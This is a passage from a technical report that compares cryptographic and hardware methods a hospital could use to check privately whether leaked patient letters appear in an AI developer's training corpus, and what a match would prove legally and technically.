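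| Hao and colleagues, few coordinates | 262,144 | 8 | about 385 s | 6.5 GB |
| Hao and colleagues, many coordinates | 262,144 | 64 | 110 s | 6.8 GB |

The other distance measures took slightly longer in Yang and colleagues' tests. With 16 coordinates and δ = 32, L∞ took 50 seconds and L1 took 56.

Both teams ran the two parties on one server with a simulated 10-gigabit connection. Over a 100-megabit connection, transferring 6.8 gigabytes would take about nine minutes. A corpus of 10 billion windows is about 38,000 times as large as the biggest set in the table.

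### Why near-copies break these protocols

The protocols in the table are fast partly because they assume that the points within each party's own set are well spaced. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold*, distinguish two common assumptions:

- The "apart" assumption requires any two points in a set to be more than a certain distance from each other. For L∞, this is 2δ or 4δ, depending on the protocol.
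- The "separate" assumption requires every point to have at least one coordinate in which it differs from all the others by more than 2δ.

A leaked letter with two copies in the corpus violates both assumptions, because two copies within δ of the hospital's letter are at most 2δ from each other. The assumptions therefore fail in the case that matters most to the hospital, when several versions of a letter are circulating. The overlapping windows in the index would cause the same problem even without reposts, and so would the hospital's own letters if many followed one template.

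Removing near-duplicates first would not solve this. If the corpus holder deleted documents until the remaining ones were all more than 2δ apart, the surviving copy could be as far as 3δ from the hospital's letter, and the lookup would miss it.

Hao and colleagues' protocol for many coordinates needs an even stronger assumption, that any two points in a set differ by more than 2δ in every coordinate. If each coordinate is a number from 0 to 255 and δ is 16, a set can contain at most eight points. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is "not entirely realistic". Their protocol for few coordinates accepts any set from the receiver, but the corpus holder is the sender. Swapping the roles would give the hospital's matching letters to the corpus holder. The work that protocol requires also grows with 2^d, where d is the number of coordinates, and 2^d is about a quadrillion at 50 coordinates.

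Yang and colleagues leave open how much accuracy their protocol would lose on data that violated the assumptions. The field is also new enough that published protocols can contain serious mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that a 2025 protocol leaked information about the sender's input by reusing a random mask, and Yang and colleagues found another leak in the same protocol.

### Comparing every pair

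Rausch and colleagues' system finds people who have registered with two aid organisations. It avoids these assumptions by comparing every pair of records. It converts each record into 511 bits with LSH, then counts the bits that differ between the two records in each pair (the Hamming distance).

Their protocol uses oblivious transfer, in which one party offers several messages and the other receives one of them. The first party does not learn which message the other received, and the other learns nothing about the rest. In the audit, a comparison would work like this:

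1. For each bit, the corpus holder chooses a random number m and offers two messages. The hospital receives m if its bit agrees with the corpus holder's and m + 1 if it doesn't.
2. The hospital adds up the messages it received, and the corpus holder adds up its random numbers. The difference between the two sums is the Hamming distance, but neither side knows both sums.
3. The corpus holder prepares a yes-or-no answer for every sum the hospital might have. The hospital uses another oblivious transfer to get the answer for its own sum.

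The hospital therefore learns whether the distance is below the threshold but not the distance itself. This reveals less than the near-copy lookup, where a client can see how many bands agree. The hospital could still test guesses, and Rausch and colleagues say that only a limit on queries can control such attacks.

Comparing one record with 1,048,576 others took 15.6 seconds on one processor core and used about 680 megabytes of traffic. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of records, so checking one letter against 10 billion windows would take about 41 hours and 6.5 terabytes of traffic. The hospital would use less traffic by downloading the entire 3.2-terabyte index.

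Spacing assumptions can be impossible to meet even for short records. Rausch and colleagues compared their protocol with one that scales better to larger sets but was slower at the sizes they compared. The other protocol requires non-matching records to be at least three times as far apart as the matching threshold. At their threshold of about a quarter of the bits, non-matching records would have to differ in about three-quarters of them. No three records can all differ from each other by that much, because at least two of the three have the same bit at each position, which limits the average distance between them to two-thirds of the bits.

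### Apple's plan to detect known abuse images

Apple designed a system for a very large number of users that combined a similarity hash with private matching. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's technical summary described these steps:

1. Apple would get hashes of known images from child-protection organisations, blind them with a secret key and put the resulting table on every phone.
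2. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, called a NeuralHash. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, and LSH turns the list into a short string of bits.
3. The phone would use the hash to choose an entry in the table, and use that entry to encrypt a small file called a safety voucher. It would upload the voucher with the photo, without learning whether there was a match.
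4. Apple's server could remove the outer layer of encryption only if the photo matched the entry.
5. Each matching voucher would contain a share of a second key. With about 30 shares from one account, the server could reconstruct this key and decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos for a human reviewer.

Phones would also send some fake matches, so that Apple couldn't count the real ones in an account below the threshold.

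Apple set the threshold to prevent false accusations. It assumed that one photo in a million would match by mistake. An account with a million photos would then have one false match on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about 1 in 10^33. Errors on hospital letters would not be independent, because one template could cause many letters to match the same wrong entry.

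Many objections concerned the list of images rather than the cryptography. Phone owners could not see what was in the blinded table, and critics feared governments would make Apple add political material. Apple responded that it would use only hashes supplied by organisations in at least two countries. Within two weeks of the announcement, developers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated images with the same hash. Apple said the extracted version was not final and that a second hash on its server would catch such cases.

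Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later argued that scanning people's private files would give data thieves new ways in and could lead to demands for wider surveillance.

One advantage of this design for the registry placement is that the party supplying the list learns about the matches. If an association of hospitals took Apple's role and the developer took the phone's, the hospitals would not have to rely on the developer to report them. But the developer could not check that the blinded list contained only medical letters, and it might suspect the hospitals of searching for something else.

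### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one. Downloading the whole database gives the same privacy but uses more traffic. PIR could replace the step in the near-copy lookup where the hospital asks for a bucket.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Amora*, explain a widely used scheme called SimplePIR. The server arranges its database in a square grid, such as this one:

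| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |

A client that wants column 2 sends the numbers 0, 1 and 0, each encrypted. For each row, the server multiplies the entries by these numbers and adds the products. For the first row, it computes 7×0 + 4×1 + 9×0 = 4, but both the calculation and the answer stay encrypted. The client decrypts the three answers and gets 4, 8 and 1.

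This requires encryption that still works when someone adds the encrypted numbers together. SimplePIR hides a number μ as:

c = a·s + e + Δμ (mod q),

where a is public and random, s is the client's secret, e is a small random error, and Δ is a scaling factor. Suppose that q = 1,000, Δ = 100, a = 123, s = 7 and e = 2. To encrypt 1, the client computes 861 + 2 + 100 = 963. To decrypt it, the client subtracts 861, which leaves 102, and rounds to the nearest hundred. Adding two encrypted numbers also adds their errors, but rounding removes these as long as they stay small. In the real scheme, a and s are long lists of numbers, and the errors make it impractical to work out s.

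The server has to process the whole database for every query, because skipping any part would reveal that the client did not want it. PIR also doesn't stop the client from reading the column it receives, so the audit would still need the OPRF to protect the entries.

For the near-copy lookup, each of the 20 tables is 160 gigabytes, which fits in a grid of 400,000 by 400,000 bytes. A column could hold two average buckets, although the corpus holder would have to limit the size of the largest buckets. If each encrypted number is 4 bytes, the query and the answer are 1.6 megabytes each. Queries and answers for all 20 tables add up to 64 megabytes per letter, or 320 gigabytes for 5,000 letters.

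The hospital must also download data in advance to decrypt the answers. With a secret of 1,024 numbers, this data takes up 33 gigabytes for all 20 tables, and the hospital needs new data whenever the index changes. The total traffic of about 353 gigabytes is 23 times that of the bucketed lookup but a ninth of the size of the full index. For a patient with one letter, the initial 33 gigabytes would be too much.

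A large company could manage the computation. At 10 gigabytes per second, about SimplePIR's reported speed on one processor core, checking 5,000 letters would take 18.5 days on one core or less than half an hour on 1,000 cores. The corpus holder would learn when the hospital searched and roughly how many letters it checked, but nothing else. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

Password services already use related cryptography. Microsoft's Password Monitor, released in the Edge browser in 2021, obtains a keyed hash of the user's credentials through an OPRF, encrypts it, and sends it to the server. The server compares it with leaked credentials without decrypting it, and returns an encrypted answer that only the browser can read.

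### Private nearest-neighbour search

A nearest-neighbour search finds the database entries most similar to a query, usually by comparing embeddings. Fast versions link each entry to several similar ones, forming a graph. The search starts at one entry, moves to the linked entry closest to the query, and repeats this until no linked entry is closer. Each step would reveal to the server roughly what the client was looking for.

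Pacmann (Zhou, Shi and Fanti, 2025) hides these steps by using PIR to fetch each entry and its links, and the client does the comparisons itself. The researchers tested the system on up to 100 million vectors and reported up to 1.3 times lower latency than earlier private systems. It reached about 90% of the search quality of a leading non-private method.

Pacmann needs a lot of traffic. Wang and colleagues point out that each PIR query fetches only one entry and that the client has to download the entire database during setup. If each window had an embedding of 384 four-byte numbers, the client would download about 15 terabytes for 10 billion windows. The client does not have to store all of it, but setup would still use almost five times as much traffic as downloading the MinHash index.

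Amora groups closely linked entries so that one PIR query can return the similarity scores for a whole group. A second database holds the links, which the client fetches only for promising entries. In its developers' tests on up to 10 million vectors, Amora used 93% to 99% less traffic during searches than Pacmann and was more accurate. The server can still observe how long the client takes between steps, which might reveal something about the query unless the client always takes the same time.

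Pacmann and Amora are unsuitable for a confidential corpus because they are designed for public databases and don't try to stop the client from learning about other entries. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving High-Dimensional Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Xu, Li and Wang, 2026) lists Panther as a private search system that protects both the query and the database. Preco uses LSH buckets, as the near-copy lookup does. It splits each request between two servers and limits what the client can learn about the database. The corpus holder would have to give a copy of its index to another organisation, and the hospital would have to trust the two not to combine their halves of the request.

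Even a perfectly private search would still have trouble telling patients apart if it relied on embeddings.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that can run a program on data that neither the operating system nor the machine's owner can read. The hospital could send its letters to an enclave that also receives the corpus. The enclave would compare the texts directly and release only the agreed answer.

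Before sending anything, both sides need to know which program is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe how remote attestation provides this information:

1. The hospital sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The processor hashes the program's code and signs the hash and the random number with a key built into the hardware.
3. The hospital checks the signature with the corresponding public key and compares the hash with that of the program it agreed to. The random number shows that the processor did not reuse an old signature.

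An enclave can run ordinary software, so it avoids many of the other approaches' compromises. It could use MinHash to find possible copies, compare the full texts and then check the patient's name. It could also return only yes or no and limit the number of queries. The shingles of 5,000 letters would take about 8 megabytes as 64-bit hashes. The 500 billion words covered by the example index come to roughly 3 terabytes of text, which a computer could read in 50 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, excluding the time needed for comparisons.

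But the owner of the machine may still see which parts of memory the program uses. If the program looks up each passage of the corpus in a table of the hospital's shingles, its memory accesses could reveal which passages match. Xu and colleagues designed a search system called ObliSC to prevent this. It pads groups of entries to the same size and follows a sequence of memory accesses that does not depend on the query. They tested it on six standard search benchmarks. However, it also assumes that the database is public.

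Other signals, such as timing and power use, can also leak information, but Duddu and He don't try to defend against these side channels. Physical access is a particular concern if the enclave is in the corpus holder's own data centre. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read memory traffic and extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. Someone with such a key could make a fake enclave look genuine. Running the enclave at an independent data centre would reduce this risk, but the corpus holder would then have to send its corpus there.

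Attestation also does not show whether the data is complete. Before loading the corpus, its holder could remove the forum where the letters appeared, and the processor would produce the same valid signature because the program had not changed.

### How the approaches compare

The figures in the table are estimates for a corpus of 10 billion windows. The tests used different kinds of data, and none measured a near-copy audit of a training corpus.

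| Approach | What the corpus holder may learn | Estimated cost | Tested scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucketed lookup | Bucket identifiers, which help it test guesses about a letter | 3 MB per letter | About 1.9 billion passwords, exact matches only |
| Fuzzy private set intersection | The number of letters | 6.5 TB per letter if the parties compare every pair | 262,144 points per side, or one record against 1,048,576 |
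| PIR with an OPRF | The number and timing of queries | 64 MB per letter, plus 33 GB in advance | PIR alone: 100 million vectors, as part of Pacmann |
| Private nearest-neighbour search | The number and timing of queries | About 15 TB for setup with Pacmann | 100 million vectors with Pacmann, 10 million with Amora |
| Enclave | Memory accesses and other side channels, or everything if someone breaks the hardware | One pass over about 3 TB of text | Six search benchmarks with ObliSC |

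## What a match or a miss proves

All the lookups described so far search an index that the developer built. If the developer left out the forum where the intruders posted the letters, every cryptographic step would still work correctly and the hospital would find nothing. A match is stronger evidence than a miss, because the developer has little reason to invent one. A miss may mean that the corpus contains no copy, that the lookup failed to recognise an altered copy, or that the index does not cover everything the model trained on.

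### Committing to the corpus before the first query

The developer can rule out some kinds of cheating by publishing a commitment to its corpus before anyone sends a query. A commitment is a short string that fixes the data without revealing it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes how to make one for a whole dataset with a Merkle tree. For four documents, it works like this:

1. The developer adds a random number to each document and hashes the result, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4. The random numbers stop other people from testing guesses about the documents.
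2. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 and h34 together and publishes the result, called the root.

To prove later that the third document was in the collection, the developer reveals the document, its random number, and the hashes h4 and h12. Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. With 10 billion documents, the proof needs 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes.

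A corpus audit is more reliable if the developer commits to its training data before it sees any queries. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification process in which a company sees the audit data before it commits to its model. If a corpus audit followed that order, the developer could learn from the first queries which hospital was searching, delete every document that mentioned it, and commit to the remaining documents.

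The developer should also commit to the index. It could build a second tree from the buckets and use a verifiable OPRF, in which the server proves that it used the same secret key for every answer. The hospital could then check that the developer had not prepared special buckets for it.

An auditor could also pick documents from the committed corpus at random and check that the index includes them. If 1% of the documents were missing from the index, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But if the developer had left out only the forum, which has 100,000 of the 10 billion documents, a sample of 300 would include a forum document only 0.3% of the time. The auditor would also have to read the sampled documents, which may contain other people's data.

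A commitment can prove that a particular document is in the collection, but it cannot rule out near-copies. It also doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that collection, since they could commit to a cleaned version and train on the original.

### Proving what a model trained on

A zero-knowledge proof of training could close this gap. As Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, define it, such a proof shows that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing else about either. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAudit that works in two stages:

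1. The developer publishes commitments to the data and the model's weights, along with a proof that training on the data produced those weights.
2. Someone else proposes a calculation on the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted works. The developer runs it and publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

The second stage could be a near-copy search. However, the researchers tested ZKAudit on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. An audit cost as little as $108 for the image classifiers and $10 for the recommender systems. For one image model, proving a training update on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision.

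Proving time grows with every training step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needs 882 seconds per step for an image model with 10 million parameters. A million steps at that speed would take 28 years, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic, but acknowledge that, according to recent analyses, such proofs are currently impractical for the largest models. Another obstacle is that the proofs reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

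Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a smaller dataset, is easier to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that some methods change only a small set of added weights. VeriLoRA, a system for proving this kind of fine-tuning, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step, according to *ReplayAudit* (2026). A run of 1,000 steps would take about 34 to 69 hours to prove.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids proving the individual steps. An authority signs a description of an approved dataset. For each layer of the model, the developer then proves that it correctly combined the change in the weights with numbers derived from the signed description. The researchers tested this on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning it on 800 biomedical questions. The paper gives the proving time as 1.45 seconds in one table and 122 seconds in another.

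This proof seems too weak for its stated purpose. A developer could apparently do the same calculation with weights trained on other data, and the paper's formal definition of a forgery covers only datasets that the authority never signed. The proof also doesn't show whether the developer used additional data, which is what the hospital wants to know.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check a random sample of training updates instead of proving every step. Their software records a fingerprint of the model's weights before and after each update, along with hashes of the update's data, and links these records in a signed chain. It checks the sampled updates by repeating them. With 1% of updates checked, the software slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

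People can later check whether the record contains a particular passage. The hashes match only exact text, so a repost with a new discharge date would match only in its unchanged fragments. A developer could add MinHash band keys to each record so that a near-copy lookup would search the data the model actually trained on, but nobody appears to have tried this.

The record also depends on the assumption that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma say their method needs open training data to protect against developers who falsely claim to have left a text out, but the hospital's problem arises because the data is closed.

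### Proving a test result for a hidden model

A developer can also prove how its model responds to a text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) does this for Min-K%, a form of membership inference that averages the log probabilities of the least probable tokens (words or word fragments) in a text. A high average suggests that the model trained on the text. The proof shows whether the average passed a threshold, but keeps the average and the model's weights secret.

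This takes about three seconds for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, but that excludes proving that the probabilities came from the model. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, proving the model's calculation took about 104 seconds for 16 tokens. For one of the 48 blocks in the much larger Qwen2.5-14B, proving just the main matrix multiplications took 95 seconds for one token. At that rate, all 48 blocks would take about 76 minutes per token.

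Liang and colleagues aim to prove a model's average performance on texts that an auditor chooses. The developer commits to the model first, so it cannot adjust the weights after seeing the texts. The proof does not cover the training data. Adding up times from separate tests of the main operations, they estimate that a proof for 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

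Both methods have a serious drawback for the hospital, because the developer must see the letter to run the model on it. Even if a developer proves that it calculated a membership score correctly, the score may still be an unreliable sign of membership.

A low score is especially hard to interpret because, as Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, failing to detect membership is not evidence of absence. They designed PRISM, which tests a whole collection of documents, to show that a model did not train on it. Two models that have never trained on the documents tend to rank them similarly by predictability, but training on them disturbs the ranking. In one experiment with Wikipedia articles, the correlation between two models' rankings was 0.84 when neither had trained on the articles and 0.25 when one had.

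PRISM needs only about 100 documents, so a hospital could use it to test its letters as a group. But PRISM also needs the probability the model assigns to each token, so the hospital would have to send the letters to the developer unless it could run the model itself.

### Running an evaluator's code on a private corpus

Another option is for the auditor to write a program and the corpus holder to run it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration of this with EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models. EleutherAI hosted a private collection of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied a set with many references to three biological agents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the collection contained information about them, and used OpenMined's PySyft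 software as follows:

1. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real collection.
2. They wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program, approved it and ran it on the real documents.
4. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, without the documents themselves.

The program ranked documents with TF-IDF, a standard search method that gives more weight to rare words. It flagged about 60 documents. The researchers knew which documents mentioned the agents, so they could measure the program's accuracy.

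| Search term | Share of relevant documents found (recall) | Share of returned documents that were relevant (precision) | Share of the collection returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |

The search for "subtilis" did best, probably because that name has fewer written variations. For influenza, the search missed 43% of the relevant documents, and about four in five of the documents it returned were irrelevant. These figures are for a simple search method that the researchers chose for illustration. EleutherAI suggests that a search based on meaning could do better.

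The demonstration is the closest published example of an outsider's search running on a private text corpus. The evaluator did not see the documents, but EleutherAI saw the search terms, so a hospital could not put its letters into such a program without revealing them. The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved program on the agreed data. OpenMined and EleutherAI list assurance on both points as future work.

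Lawfare describes a later demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect each other's code. Attestation by trusted hardware could show which program ran, but the corpus holder would still choose the data it ran on.

### Measuring misses with control records

The documents that mentioned the biological agents served as control records, which are texts the auditor knows are in the corpus. A near-copy audit could mix altered versions of such texts with the hospital's letters and count how many the lookup finds.

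If the lookup's recall is R and the n controls are independent, it finds all of them with probability R^n. At 90% recall, it would find all 30 controls only 4.2% of the time. So if it finds all 30, the auditor can be 95% confident that recall is above 0.05^(1/30), or about 90%.

| Controls | Found | Recall is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 30 | 90% |
| 30 | 29 | 85% |
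| 30 | 28 | 80% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 299 | 99% |

The hospital can use recall to interpret a miss. Suppose it starts by assuming a 50% chance that a particular letter is in the corpus. A miss lowers that chance to 9% if recall is 90%, but only to 30% if recall is 57%, as in the influenza search.

These figures apply only to records that resemble the controls. The near-copy lookup always finds an unaltered copy that lines up with a window, but its three-band rule finds only 12% of copies with a similarity of 0.57. The lookup could therefore find all 30 unaltered controls and still miss most of the heavily edited reposts. The controls should have the same length, template text and kinds of edits as the copies the hospital is looking for. They should also come from a range of similar websites, because 30 controls from one forum mostly test whether the index includes that forum.

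The corpus holder must not be able to recognise the controls. Otherwise, it could keep them in the index and remove whatever it wanted to hide. If the auditor took the controls from a well-known public dataset, for example, the corpus holder could calculate the bucket identifiers for every text in that dataset and look for those identifiers among the queries.

An auditor could invent discharge letters and post them on ordinary websites long before the developer collected its data. The letters would look like real leaks, but the auditor could not be sure that the developer's crawler had found them or that its filters had kept them. If the lookup did not find a letter, that would be only weak evidence that the lookup had failed.

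Alternatively, the auditor could choose random documents from the committed corpus as controls. The developer would know which ones, because it has to reveal them, but it could not change the index to suit them if it had already committed to the index and the secret key. It could still recognize the control queries by their bucket identifiers and refuse or delay the others, so the hospital should treat any unanswered query as a failed test. Few random documents would resemble medical letters, so the auditor might need a very large sample. Nobody appears to have tested either approach in a near-copy audit.

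### Whether the model has memorised the letter

A copy in the corpus does not necessarily cause harm, because models reproduce only some of the text they train on. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), larger models memorise more, and long passages increase memorisation. The survey also cites research in which models generated ten times as much memorised text when developers had not removed duplicates.

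*Merlin* (2026) cites work by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, who found that a near-copy can add about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. By that measure, ten lightly edited reposts of a letter would have about the same effect as eight identical ones. Heavily edited copies should have a smaller effect.

The hospital may therefore learn more from the number of copies than from the fact of a match. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tests ways to predict which texts a model will memorise, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It counts exact duplicates and uses MinHash to count near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.8. These counts predicted memorisation well in datasets with a lot of duplication. On chatbot conversations and emails from the energy company Enron, the counts combined with features of the text were better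 predictors than measurements taken from the model itself, for two of the models. The experiments tested fine-tuning, so the results may differ for a model's original training.

Near-copies can also make memorisation harder to measure. A common method compares models trained with and without a document. If a near-copy remains in the data, removing the document may make little difference, even though the model can still reproduce it. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that this measure can be inadequate when near-duplicates are present. For the same reason, deleting one copy of Anna Bell's letter might not stop a model from learning it.

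A model can produce text that an exact search does not find in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They identified texts that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them, in part because near-copies remained in the data. They also built datasets that contained no long run of words from a text but still taught a model to complete it.

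A near-copy lookup would find some versions that an exact search misses, but it would still miss short fragments and heavily altered copies. Even a search that found every copy above its similarity threshold could not guarantee that a model will never produce the letter.

### What a match lets a patient demand

In the European Union, a match would help patients use their rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people ask whether an organisation is processing their personal data and obtain a copy. These rights belong to the patient, although the hospital could help with a request. Yoon and colleagues cite Article 15 as one reason to develop proofs of membership.

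Under Article 11, a company can decline such a request if it shows that it cannot identify the person in its data, unless the person provides information that makes identification possible. The company in the Irish complaint described earlier raised a similar difficulty. With the number of a matching window, the company would know exactly where to look.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data deleted in certain situations, including when the processing is unlawful, or when the person objects and the company has no overriding reason to keep the data. Article 9 adds stricter rules for health data, with an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. The exception would not cover a letter that intruders posted.

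The developer might dispute the match, because the hospital does the final comparison on its own computer. The patient could then complain to a data protection authority, which can demand access to the data and read the window itself.

Deleting the letter from the corpus does not change a model already trained on it, and regulators have disagreed about whether a person's rights extend to the model. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, so people cannot demand deletion from the model itself. Under that view, they could still exercise their rights over the output of a system that uses the model.

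The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in an opinion that December. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining that data from it is insignificant, which authorities must assess case by case. It added that authorities could order a company to delete a model it had developed unlawfully, if that was proportionate.

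Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to filter the model's answers about the patient, which leaves the weights unchanged. A patient who wanted more than a filter would have a stronger case with evidence that the model could reproduce the letter. Getting that evidence requires entering part of the letter into the model, which would reveal that part to the developer unless the person testing the model could run it on their own computer.
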